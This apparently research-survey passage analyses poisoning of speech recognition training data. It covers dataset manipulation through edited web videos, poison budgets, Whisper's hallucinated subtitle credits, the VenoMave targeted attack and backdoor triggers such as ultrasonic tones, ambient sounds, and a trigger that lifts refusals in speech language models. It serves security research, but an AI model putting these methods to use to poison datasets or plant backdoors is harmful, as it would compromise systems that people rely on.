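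Trimming might be more useful to an attacker. Suppose a dataset lists the clip from 60 to 62 seconds in a video with the transcript "turn on the lights", and the same speaker says "turn off the lights" at 65 seconds. If the uploader cuts five seconds from the start of the video, everyone who downloads the clip afterwards gets "turn off the lights" paired with the transcript "turn on the lights". The voice, transcript and listed times all stay the same. This would work only on datasets that publish links and time stamps, and checking a hash of the audio would catch it. None of the sources discussed here reports anyone trying it.

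Publishing copies of the audio prevents these later changes, but it also preserves whatever the audio contained when it was copied. If YouTube removes a malicious video after a collector has copied it, the copies remain available, much as vandalism remains in a Wikipedia snapshot taken before editors reverted it.

Frontrunning adds little on YouTube because other users can't revert a video. An attacker can upload one and leave it up for years until somebody collects it. But the attacker has less certainty than the buyer of a listed domain, because a new video might never enter any dataset, and the attacker may not find out if it does.

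### A share of the data or a number of clips?

Estimates of how much audio an attacker would need depend on which experiment one extrapolates from, and how. Aghakhani and colleagues' targeted attack poisoned 0.17% of the training audio. The same share of Whisper's original dataset would be about 1,156 hours. Papi and colleagues put the training data of Whisper large-v3 at more than four million hours, of which 0.17% would be over 6,800 hours. If only about a quarter of uploaded clips survive selection, as in LAION-Audio-XL, the attacker would have to upload roughly four times as much.

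In small languages, 0.17% of the data is far less audio. Granary has 275,000 hours of English but only 933 of Ukrainian, and 0.17% of the Ukrainian is 95 minutes. For Armenian, Tadevosyan and colleagues found only 145 hours of unlabelled speech, of which 0.17% is 15 minutes, an amount one person could record in an afternoon. The calculation is less simple for multilingual models, because speech in other languages also shapes the weights, but a stranger could plausibly supply a large share of the data for a model of a single small language.

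All these figures assume that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data. If it needs a fixed amount instead, the 117 seconds that Aghakhani and colleagues used on average in their larger training set might be enough for Whisper too. The amounts of audio needed under the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 36,000.

For text language models, the evidence suggests that poisoning takes a roughly fixed number of documents, however large the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained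 ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Doubling or halving the clean data for the two smaller models made little difference. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model to make it switch from English to German at a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

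If 250 clips were enough to poison a speech model, the attack would be easy. At FAMA's average of 16 seconds a clip, they would total 67 minutes of audio. LAION-Audio-XL averages 36 clips a video with a 27% survival rate, so about 26 videos would yield 250 surviving clips.

Souly and colleagues tested only text, however, and their finding has not been shown for speech. Some of it may transfer. A rare beep paired with a false transcript resembles their trigger phrase, since few clean clips contain the beep and would counteract the false pairing. The finding fits targeted poisoning of a word like "on" less well, because clean recordings of the word counteract the poison, and a larger dataset contains more of them. The attacker may also be unable to choose the transcripts used for training. Souly and colleagues wrote the gibberish themselves, whereas a speech pipeline with pseudo-labels would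 replace a false transcript with Whisper's output. So the finding is most relevant to recognisers trained on uploaders' own captions, and somebody should repeat the experiment on one of those.

### Speakers who alter their own recordings

Some people might have defensible reasons to poison training data. WaveFuzz, a 2022 clean-label poisoning method by Ge and colleagues, lets people spoil their own recordings for models that recognise speakers or spoken commands. Many such models use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the mel spectrum in each frame. WaveFuzz changes the waveform so that these coefficients mislead the model, while people can still understand the words. Ge and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 6.07% when they poisoned 10% of the training data, and by 19.78% when they used 10% poisoned data to fine-tune an existing model.

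Given these results, an individual speaker has little protection from large collectors. Ten percent of Granary is 64,000 hours, more than any single speaker has online. Even if thousands of people used WaveFuzz, developers might notice the drop in accuracy and discard the altered clips, which would still suit speakers who only want their recordings left out.

Speakers can control a much larger share of the training data in voice cloning, because someone who wants to imitate one person may fine-tune a speech synthesiser on that person's recordings alone. If the speaker altered all of those recordings before posting them, 100% of the fine-tuning data is poisoned. SafeSpeech, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed for this case. It uses a surrogate model to compute faint noise, which the speaker adds to recordings before uploading them so that a synthesiser trained on them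 produces poor speech. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the protection also worked on synthesisers other than the surrogate and against attackers who adapted their methods to get around it.

Many cloning systems no longer need to train on the victim's voice. The developer trains the model on other people's voices, and the user gives it a few seconds of the victim's speech to copy. Noise that blocks such a system is evasion, not poisoning. Noise that spoils fine-tuning may not stop a finished model from copying a voice, and vice versa, so the two kinds of protection need separate tests. Against a finished model, the speaker also has to protect every recording, because one clean clip from an old video may be enough to copy the voice.

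## Has unverified web audio already taught a model something nobody intended?

Whisper has almost certainly learned something unintended from unverified web audio, without an attacker's involvement. When given silence or background noise, it often writes a line that belongs at the end of an online video. In *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people report "Thank you for watching!" and a credit to Amara.org, a site where volunteers subtitle videos. Users in another thread, *Subtítulos creados por Amara.org*, complain of the same credit in Spanish and French. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* collects more examples from Whisper's GitHub page. In Arabic, complete silence becomes "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". A German user got a subtitling credit to the broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017, and a Romanian transcript ended with a reminder to like and subscribe.

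### How a credit could become attached to silence

A GitHub user whom Healy quotes gives the usual explanation. Whisper learned partly from YouTube audio and its subtitles. Subtitlers often add a credit after the last spoken line, when the video may contain only music, applause or silence.

The way OpenAI prepared its data makes this plausible. Radford, Kim and colleagues report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that OpenAI cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within that time. Suppose a video ends with 30 seconds of silence, where a volunteer has added the subtitle "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". Training on that silence paired with the credit makes the model more likely to output the credit for silent audio.

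OpenAI also trained on segments without speech, for which the correct output was a special no-speech marker, but it used only a sample of them. The paper doesn't say how large the sample was or how OpenAI recognised these segments. If it went by missing captions, the sampling would have made the problem worse. For identical silent inputs, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training data:

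p(no speech | silence) = Nₑ / (Nₑ + N_c)

Nₑ is the number of silent segments with the no-speech marker and N_c the number with a credit. With 900 of the first and 100 of the second, the probability is 90%. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the 900, it falls to 90/190, or 47%. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

A fall like that would matter because Whisper's software discards text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. Radford and colleagues used both conditions because they found the no-speech probability insufficient by itself. A credit that the model has seen many times, word for word, should score well above −1, so the software would keep it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues,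 2026) reports that invented text often comes with high confidence and a low no-speech probability.

OpenAI traced a related error in Whisper to its training transcripts, many of which named the speaker. During development, the model tended to insert speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues removed the error by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without such names. Because they had access to the training data, their report is better evidence than the credits are that a recogniser can learn from captions to write words nobody said.

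Whisper's subtitle credits closely resemble a backdoor. Silence triggers a credit, while ordinary speech still produces ordinary transcripts. Testing only on speech would miss the fault, just as it would miss a planted backdoor. But nobody chose this trigger or output, and the subtitlers presumably only wanted recognition for their work.

### How often Whisper invents text

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported the first large outside test in *Careless Whisper*. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews, some of them with people who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, through Whisper using OpenAI's service. Whisper added invented text to 1.4% of the segments, with a rate of 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Segments with invented text contained slightly more non-vocal time (29% against 26%), which is consistent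 with a link between silence and invented text.

Only 8% of the 312 invented passages resembled credits, in that they used the language of video hosts or newscasters, thanked viewers or pointed to websites. In a more typical case, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter" and Whisper went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, which a caption credit can't explain. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper relies too heavily on its language modelling, so the decoder continues the text without support from the audio. Their method may have missed some credits, because it looked for text that changed between two runs, and a memorised sign-off could come out the same both times.

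Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable made-up text when tested on 187 of the affected segments. However, those segments were chosen because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favours its rivals. By December 2023 Whisper still failed on only 12 of the 187, probably because OpenAI had updated the service to skip silent periods.

Tests on audio without any speech give much higher rates. In 2025 Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on such recordings, and it produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026). The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers or imitations of animal sounds, and the rate varied with clip length. The paper's own examples include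 a jackhammer transcribed as "thank you", an idling engine as "so" and a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog".

Whisper's invented phrases are repetitive. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) merged four public lists, two of them from Barański and colleagues, into a single list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. He then ran large-v3 on 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector had found no speech. The output exactly matched a listed phrase in 53.6% of cases. For large-v3-turbo, a faster version with fewer decoder layers, the share was 72.1%.

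Published hallucination rates for the same model differ widely because researchers count differently. On 42 clips of room noise, Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% but wrote something, even if only a full stop, for all of them. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city sounds, Aparin and colleagues report a rate of 96% for large-v3, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 76%. Aparin and colleagues count every clip that gets past Whisper's two checks applied together. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard clips based on the no-speech probability alone, so they count fewer.

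### Were there too few silent examples?

A rival explanation is that Whisper was rarely trained on silence paired with an empty transcript, so it never learned to output nothing. Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues mention this as one hypothesis in *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025). When they retrained Whisper on more than 56,000 hours of Swedish at the National Library of Sweden, they included 100 hours without speech or text. Their models made far fewer errors on Swedish speech, but they published no separate test on silence, so the effect of those 100 hours is unknown.

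Zolkepli's experiments come closer to testing the idea. In 33 runs, he fine-tuned large-v3 on a mixture in which 77% of the clips had no speech and an empty transcript. Among the runs that kept their accuracy on English, the share of speechless recordings for which the model produced words fell from 99.9% to between 80% and 97%. The starting figure is so high partly because he had searched for recordings on which large-v3 failed. The extra silent examples helped a little, but that doesn't show that a lack of them caused the problem, because they would also weaken a false link between silence and credits.

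The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of empty examples could explain why Whisper writes something, but not why it credits Nancy Qunqar or ZDF. Phrases that specific must have come from the training text. It is less clear whether the model learned to connect them with silence in particular. It may have learned only that they are common in captions, and produce common text whenever the audio has no usable information. That would also fit "so" and "thank you".

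Outsiders can't decide between these possibilities while OpenAI keeps the training set private. They would need to know how many silent segments carried credits, how many had the no-speech marker, and how common the credits were elsewhere. They also can't trace a phrase to particular videos or rule out that somebody planted one, though nothing suggests anyone did, and caption credits are enough to explain the phrases.

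Researchers could test the mechanism on a similar model. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) published identifiers for about three million hours of English web audio with 17 million transcripts, and trained models with Whisper's architecture on a filtered part of it. They found a "non-trivial number" of transcripts that were unrelated to the audio, as well as partial and badly timed ones. A researcher could count the credits over silence in this collection, train one small model with them and another without, and compare what the two models output when nobody speaks. The smallest OLMoASR model has 39 million parameters, so a university group should be able to do this.

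### Attempts to remove the behaviour

Two of the 2026 methods leave Whisper's weights alone and alter its internal activations while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala took non-speech clips on which Whisper invented text and others on which it stayed quiet, then found the main directions in which the decoder's activations differed. Their software removes those directions from each activation vector h:

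h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. The edit used only four directions for large-v3. The rate of invented text, averaged over three model sizes and three sets of sounds, fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. The edit also made large-v3 reject about one in ten clips of real speech as silence. A gated version, which edits the activations only when Whisper already detects likely silence, left the average rate of invented text at 3.74%. With this version, large-v3 rejected 2.86% of clean English clips and 1.40% of harder ones.

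Aparin and colleagues worked on the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, and adjusted the ten features most useful for predicting invented text. The rate of invented text for large-v3 fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. English transcription became moderately less accurate, but on one Chinese test the character error rate rose from 10.54% to 66.24%, partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

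Zolkepli changed the model's weights through fine-tuning. Training on silent clips alone made the model less likely to transcribe real speech, so he also generated 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice says phrases such as "thank you for watching". The model then had to learn to write these phrases only when they were spoken, rather than never. Adding these clips reduced invented text in 31 of 33 paired runs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%) and for 47.8% of the difficult real recordings. It recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

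The table compares these methods on large-v3 with two others. Calm-Whisper, by Wang and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes the few decoder components most responsible for the invented text. WhisperX puts a separate voice detector in front of the recogniser.

| Method | Test audio without speech | Invented text, before and after | Word error rate on clean English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper, as reported by Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | 96.0% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
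| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, gated | Average of three sets | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.1% → 6.2% |
| WhisperX, as tested by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Average of three sets | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.1% → 2.7% |
| Zolkepli, best model | Recordings chosen for failure | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

The voice detector looks like the best option for anyone who can run one. It removed nearly as much invented text as the gated edit, rejected no English speech in the test and improved accuracy. But the model keeps the learned behaviour, so the behaviour returns if somebody runs Whisper without the detector.

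Zolkepli also worries about models trained on Whisper's transcripts. Developers of datasets such as Granary filter out phrases Whisper is known to invent, but the new model then never sees a silent clip with the correct, empty transcript. He argues that it can therefore inherit Whisper's fault from data that looks clean. He didn't test this on models trained on Granary, and the developers of one such model, Canary-1B-v2, added non-speech audio to prevent it.

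### What a deliberate attacker could learn from it

Radford and colleagues report that OpenAI removed captions that looked machine-written, checked that the text was in the language of the audio, and inspected large sources with high error rates by hand. A credit typed by a person in the right language passes the first two checks, and one false line at the end of an accurate file hardly raises its error rate. A false line typed by an attacker would be just as hard to catch, at least where the developer trains on the captions themselves.

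The case doesn't show how many such lines an attacker would need. Credits to Amara.org or a broadcaster may appear in thousands of videos by unconnected people, far more than one stranger could easily upload. An attacker would also want a particular output, whereas Whisper's response to silence varies with the language and the recording. On the other hand, Whisper also trained on correctly labelled silence, which counteracted the credits, and a rare beep would have far fewer correctly labelled examples to counteract an attacker's text.

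Users noticed the fault because recordings often contain silence and a subtitle credit in the middle of an interview is obviously wrong. If a model had instead learned to write a plausible command after a sound that only the attacker uses, ordinary users would have had nothing to report.

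## How can altered recordings make a recogniser mishear one chosen utterance?

An attacker can alter some of a recogniser's training recordings so that the trained model mistakes the sounds of one word in a chosen, unaltered recording for those of another. VenoMave, by Aghakhani and colleagues, was the first attack of this kind on speech recognition. In their running example, a recogniser trained on the poisoned data transcribes a recording of "three eight two" as 392. The attacker adds noise to short stretches of training recordings, in this case of the word "nine", and leaves their transcripts unchanged. The attacker doesn't control the training run or get feedback from the victim's model.

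### Choosing the sounds to imitate

VenoMave attacks hybrid recognisers, in which a neural network assigns each audio frame to a sound state and a decoder then searches for the most likely words. In the example, "eight" has five states (8₁ to 8₅), "nine" has three (9₁ to 9₃), and the spoken "eight" lasts six frames, although a real one would last dozens. A clean network labels the six frames 8₁ 8₂ 8₃ 8₄ 8₄ 8₅. The attacker wants the network to produce labels that the decoder turns into "nine", and several sequences would work.

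VenoMave picks a sequence whose proportions are typical of real speech. If 9₂ is three times as common as 9₁ in the training recordings, it chooses 9₁ 9₂ 9₂ 9₂ 9₃ 9₃. When Aghakhani and colleagues instead chose a validly ordered sequence at random, the attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 60%.

The attacker now has six smaller problems, one for each frame. The frame that sounds like 8₁ must come out as 9₁, the next must change from 8₂ to 9₂, and so on. For each of them, the attacker selects training frames that really do belong to the wanted state, so the frames for 9₂ come from the middle of genuine "nines". The original state determines how many frames to alter:

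poison frames = r × (frames of the original state in the training set), rounded up

The attacker sets the budget r. If the training set contained 20,000 frames of 8₂, a budget of 0.005 would mean altering 100 frames of 9₂. A common state needs more poisoned frames because the model also learns from the genuine frames of that state, which make it more likely to label the target correctly.

### Surrounding the target

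The layers before the network's final layer turn a frame into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The final layer is a linear classifier. It scores each state with a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and predicts the state with the highest score.

Suppose each frame is described by only two numbers and the target frame, an 8₁, is at (3, 2). The attacker alters two frames of 9₁ until they are at (1, 4) and (5, 0), whose average is (3, 2). Suppose also that the score for 9₁ exceeds the score for 8₁ by 2a + b − 3 at any point (a, b). This lead is 3 at one poison frame, 7 at the other and 5 at the target. With any other weights, the lead at the target would still be the average of the leads at the two poison frames. Training pushes the lead above zero at both poison frames because they are labelled 9₁, so the lead at the target must also be above zero.

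The rule comes from research on images. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) proved that every linear classifier is certain to put the target in the same class as the poisons only if the target lies inside the shape the poisons form around it. Two poisons very near the target but on the same side of it don't guarantee this, because a classifier can still draw its boundary between them and the target.

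Their attack stopped pushing once the target was just inside the shape, so a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's could put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, aimed for the centre instead, which worked more often and took about a twelfth of the time. VenoMave uses the same objective for each target frame:

L = 1/(2M) × Σₘ ‖Φₘ(x) − (1/P) Σₚ Φₘ(xₚ)‖² / ‖Φₘ(x)‖²

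Here x is the target frame, x₁ to x_P are its poison frames, and Φₘ(x) is the point where surrogate model m places x. L measures how far the target lies from the average of its poisons, summed over M surrogates. Dividing by ‖Φₘ(x)‖² stops a surrogate from dominating the sum just because its coordinates are large. The attacker calculates how each small change to the poison waveforms would affect L, makes the changes that reduce it, and repeats.

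The attack is difficult because the victim trains from scratch and so ends up with a different Φ. In image research, most attacks of the same family had failed for this reason. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports that an older method, which moves poisons as close as possible to the target, never succeeded against networks trained from scratch. In the benchmark *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), every attack but one succeeded less than 3% of the time on a standard set of small images when the victim trained from scratch. The exception, *Witches' Brew* (2020), reached 26%. It imitates the target's effect on the training updates rather than its position. Attacks did better on another image set, where Bullseye Polytope reached 44%.

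VenoMave deals with this by retraining the surrogates repeatedly. In each round, the attacker trains several of them from scratch on the current poisoned data, each from a different random start, and adjusts the poison to suit them. The attacker then trains one more model to stand in for the victim's. If that model mishears the target, the attack is ready. Otherwise the attacker starts another round, up to a maximum of 20. The attacker hopes the poison will eventually stop needing changes because it already works in whatever feature space a new training run produces. The success rate rose from 43.3% with one surrogate to 76.7% with two and 86.7% with eight.

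### How often it worked

The main experiment used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit strings with 8,623 training recordings. Aghakhani and colleagues picked 30 test recordings of single digits as targets and, for each, a random wrong digit for the model to output. They crafted a separate set of poisoned recordings for each target and trained a new victim model on it. The attacker knew everything about the victim's training except its random seed.

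| Budget r | Audio altered, on average | Recordings altered, on average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.2 seconds (0.04%) | 96 (1.1%) | 23.3% |
| 0.003 | 15.9 seconds (0.10%) | 248 (2.9%) | 76.7% |
| 0.005 | 25.4 seconds (0.17%) | 388 (4.5%) | 86.7% |
| 0.01 | 48.7 seconds (0.32%) | 694 (8.0%) | 83.3% |

The poisoning rate usually quoted for VenoMave, 0.17%, counts only the altered frames, which total about 25 seconds of audio. Those frames are spread over 388 recordings, with about 66 milliseconds in each, so the attacker has to control 4.5% of the training recordings. An attacker who contributed all 388 as new recordings of average length would have to supply about 11 minutes of speech.

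The second experiment used Speech Commands, which has more words and a training set 5.5 times as long. The attack succeeded for 11 of 15 targets (73.3%), using an average of 116.73 seconds of altered audio, or 0.14% of the training audio. By the same reasoning, an attacker would need to control about 1,400 one-second clips, or 23 minutes of audio. The altered audio ranged from 32 seconds for turning "learn" into "on" to 218 seconds for turning "six" into "seven".

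These figures come from the version published at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2023. In an earlier preprint, Aghakhani and colleagues gave 80.0% for Speech Commands, but the table in that preprint also lists 11 successes in 15 attempts, so the correct figure is 73.3%. Both experiments are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 45% to 92% for 11 successes in 15 attempts and about 69% to 96% for 26 in 30.

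The poisoned digit recognisers had a word error rate of about 2.2% on the ordinary test set, compared with about 1.2% for a clean one. A developer who had a clean model for comparison might notice the difference, but most would not have one. Checking individual words would not have revealed the attack either, because the models made slightly fewer errors on the two digits involved than on the others. A larger network lost no accuracy, and the attack still worked on it 83.3% of the time.

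An attacker can also replace several words by running several attacks at once. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to change every digit in strings of two, three and four digits, for example from "oh eight nine" to "seven six two". They tested 20 strings of each length and succeeded on 75%, 60% and 60% of them. These rates are close to the 75%, 65% and 56% expected if the attack on each word succeeded independently 86.7% of the time. At that rate, replacing all the words in a ten-word sentence would work about a quarter of the time. But an attacker may need to change only one word, such as "on" to "off" to reverse a command. All these attacks replaced one word with another, so we can't tell from them whether the method can add or remove words.

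### What listeners heard

Aghakhani and colleagues asked 23 English speakers to transcribe poisoned recordings from 12 successful attacks, without telling them which recordings had been altered. The participants wrote the original words for 87.1% of the recordings. So most of the poison is clean-label, but some is not, because the attack does not limit the noise it adds. The preprint had "Clean-Label Poisoning" in its title, and the conference version has "Targeted Poisoning". *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found the same problem in some image attacks, whose supposedly clean-label poison did not look natural to a person.

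Aghakhani and colleagues overstate the result of their listening test when they conclude that checking training data by hand would not prevent such attacks. If people mishear 13% of the 388 poisoned recordings, about 50 would fail a check against their transcripts, which might be enough to make a careful collector suspicious. The participants also only wrote down the words, so the test doesn't show whether the recordings sounded strange. Within the altered frames, the speech was on average only about 1.6 times as powerful as the noise, though each burst of noise was very short.

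Hiding the noise made the attack much weaker. Aghakhani and colleagues used a model of human hearing to estimate how loud noise can be before the speech no longer masks it, and limited how far the added noise could exceed that threshold. With a margin of 20 decibels, all 30 attacks failed. The success rate was 43.3% at 30 decibels and 80% at 50 decibels. Tightening the limit to 30 decibels also didn't help listeners understand the recordings, 85.0% of which they transcribed correctly.

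### One recording or one speaker?

VenoMave is designed for a recording that the attacker already has, but it often still works when that recording is played through a loudspeaker. In simulated rooms, the success rate was between 33.3% and 73.3% for digits and between 20% and 60% for Speech Commands, and it was usually lower in rooms with more echo. In a real room with a small loudspeaker and an iPhone, it was 73.3% for digits and 33.3% for Speech Commands. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the room in advance.

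The attack may not work when a person says the words again, because no two utterances are identical. The conference paper does not test this, but the first preprint does, using an early version of the attack on 12 targets. When that attack succeeded, the model also misheard the speaker's other recordings of the same digit, but only 13% of the time on average for one network and 24% for another. In about half the cases, the attack had no effect on the other recordings. The best result was for a speaker whose "nine" was misheard as "one" in 71% of other recordings.

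So the attack on Alice would probably work on a stored recording of her saying "turn on the lights", but would probably fail when she next gives the command herself. This limits its uses, because an attacker who can play a recording near a voice assistant could play the command they want instead. VenoMave makes more sense for audio that other people will play or transcribe unchanged, such as a television advertisement or a recorded interview that a court wants transcribed.

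Crafting poison against several recordings of the same speaker might help the attack work on unseen recordings of that speaker. With images, using several photographs of an object raised the Bullseye Polytope attack's success rate on unseen photographs of it by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, with no extra poison. Aghakhani and colleagues suggested doing the same for speech but left it to future work.

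### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs little information about the victim. Success rates stayed between 83.3% and 86.7% when the victim used a different network, different training settings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a harder test, Aghakhani and colleagues gave the attacker recordings from half the training speakers and trained the victim on the other half plus the poison. The attack still worked for 26 of 30 targets.

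However, the two halves came from one collection, with the same vocabulary and similar recording conditions. The attacker also knew that the victim was a hybrid recogniser and which pronunciation dictionary it used. Someone poisoning a commercial recogniser might have to guess all of this.

The same test gives weak evidence on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. When the victim trained on both halves of the speakers, the clean data doubled but the poison stayed the same, and the attack worked for 24 targets instead of 26. That difference could easily be chance, so doubling the clean data may have had little effect, which would suggest a fixed amount. However, the attack on Speech Commands used 4.6 times as much poison as the one on TIDIGITS for 5.5 times as much training audio, which looks more like a fixed share. But the vocabularies and networks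 also differed, and VenoMave's budget formula adds poison in proportion to the clean frames whether or not the attack needs it.

Poison designed for training from scratch succeeded less often when the victim first trained on clean recordings and then fine-tuned on poisoned ones. The success rate fell from 83.3% to 63.3%.

### Does it work on newer recognisers?

Aghakhani and colleagues tried the attack once on an end-to-end model, which had about 4.5 million parameters, 17 times as many as the hybrid's network. They used the poison from their 11 successes on Speech Commands to train it, and it misheard the target in four of the 11 cases (36.4%). This is encouraging for an attacker, since the poison was made for a completely different design. But the model was a keyword classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work on a model that writes whole sentences.

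In principle, the same geometry applies to models like Whisper, whose decoder ends in a linear layer that scores every possible next word piece. An attacker could try to surround the point from which the model would write "eight". However, that point depends on the whole recording and the text so far, not on a single frame. The training data also has no frame labels from which the attacker could tell which few milliseconds to alter. An attacker would probably have to optimise entire recordings, and would still need surrogate models that resemble the victim.

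Targeted poisoning has also worked on newer classifiers, as a way to check whether somebody trained on a dataset. In *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification*, Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier altered 1% of a dataset so that a model trained on it would give distinctive answers to certain secret inputs. In tests on transformer models, using Speech Commands and a collection of everyday sounds, they detected the use of the data with high confidence. Their secret inputs are deliberately unlike the training data, which should make the task easier than VenoMave's, whose targets are ordinary words. Like VenoMave's end-to-end test, these experiments used models that assign a label, so they don't show whether the method would work on a recogniser with a large vocabulary.

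### Why checking the input doesn't help

Many defences against evasion examine the audio when the model is in use. Some look for traces of added noise. Others compress or filter the audio slightly and check whether the transcript changes, because small changes often stop carefully computed noise from working. Defences against backdoors may look for a trigger. The recording of "three eight two" has no added noise and no trigger. A clean model would transcribe the same recording correctly, so the audio alone cannot reveal the attack.

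A check that also looks at how the model responds might work better. Echoes made many of the attacks fail, and the early version rarely affected other recordings by the same speaker, so the poisoned model may mishear only a fairly small set of sounds. A defender could run the recogniser on several slightly altered copies of each recording and flag the recording if the transcripts conflict. Aghakhani and colleagues did not try this. The check would also flag a good deal of ordinary mumbled or noisy speech, which recognisers already transcribe inconsistently.

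## How are hidden triggers planted in speech recognisers and speech language models?

VenoMave's attacker had to pick one recording in advance and craft the poison around it. A backdoor should also work on recordings made after training, as long as they contain the trigger.

### How a model learns a trigger

Training changes a model most where the model is most wrong. With the usual loss, each training example raises the score of its own label in proportion to

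1 − p(label | recording)

where p is the probability that the model currently gives that label. Suppose an attacker adds a beep to recordings of "turn on the lights" and labels them "unlock the door". At first the model gives the false label a probability of perhaps 1%, so the push is 0.99, close to the maximum. The words can't account for the label, because many clean recordings of the same words have the right one, and these push the model back whenever it starts to connect the words with "unlock the door". Only the beep separates the poisoned recordings from the clean ones. The weights that respond to the beep therefore keep growing until the beep is enough to produce the false label. Clean recordings don't contain the beep, so they do little to stop this, and accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changes.

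In a recogniser that writes sentences, the same push applies to every word piece. But the trigger may only have to make the model start the target phrase, because each piece also depends on the text so far. Once the model has written "unlock", that word makes "the door" more likely.

When the labels are correct, training barely pushes the model to learn the beep. If somebody in the recording really says "unlock the door", the model soon gives that label a probability of 99%, so the push falls to 0.01 and the model doesn't need the beep. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed this with photographs. They added a small pattern to correctly labelled images of one class, but even when a quarter of that class had the pattern, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one choice of class.

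One attack on image classifiers made the poisoned images hard to classify, either by altering each image slightly so that a separate model got it wrong or by using an image generator to blend it towards another class. This weakened the usual evidence for the label, so the model being trained relied on the trigger pattern instead. Clean-label backdoors in speech use the same idea.

### What can serve as a trigger

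Any sound or property of speech, not just a beep, may work as a trigger if it survives the conversion to features and is consistent enough for the model to learn.

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a 21,000 Hz tone, too high for people to hear, as the trigger. They added it to a few clips from Speech Commands and changed the labels. With 200 poisoned clips, a 20-millisecond pulse worked almost every time on two keyword classifiers, and tones of a quarter of a second or longer often worked with only 20 clips. A third classifier, which had an attention layer, was harder to poison. The tone also changed the answers of a poisoned classifier running on a phone when the researchers played it through laptop and home-cinema speakers.

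This trigger's weakness is that it needs a high sampling rate. Koffas and colleagues had to convert the dataset from 16,000 to 44,100 samples a second, because a recording at the lower rate can't hold a 21,000 Hz tone. When Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) tried the tone at 16,000 samples a second in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, it succeeded only 14.6% of the time on one ten-word classifier and 2.5% on another. Whisper also works at 16,000 samples a second. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that below 42,000 samples a second their attacker would have to modify the whole training set, which no ordinary contributor can do.

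Xin and colleagues chose rain, a whistle and bird calls instead. On the same two classifiers, these triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time when the researchers poisoned 5% of the training set and changed the labels. They also recorded people speaking while cicadas were singing, and the cicadas worked as a trigger. But an attacker who relies on the weather can't choose when the model fails, and users may notice that their voice assistant malfunctions whenever it rains.

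In speech language models, the trigger can be the way someone talks. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the recording had a certain property. They altered 5% of the recordings, at most 100 clips, and paired them with answers that complied with the requests. They assume an attacker who has full access to the model but does not control the training procedure.

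| Trigger | Average attack success rate on three speech language models |
|---|---|
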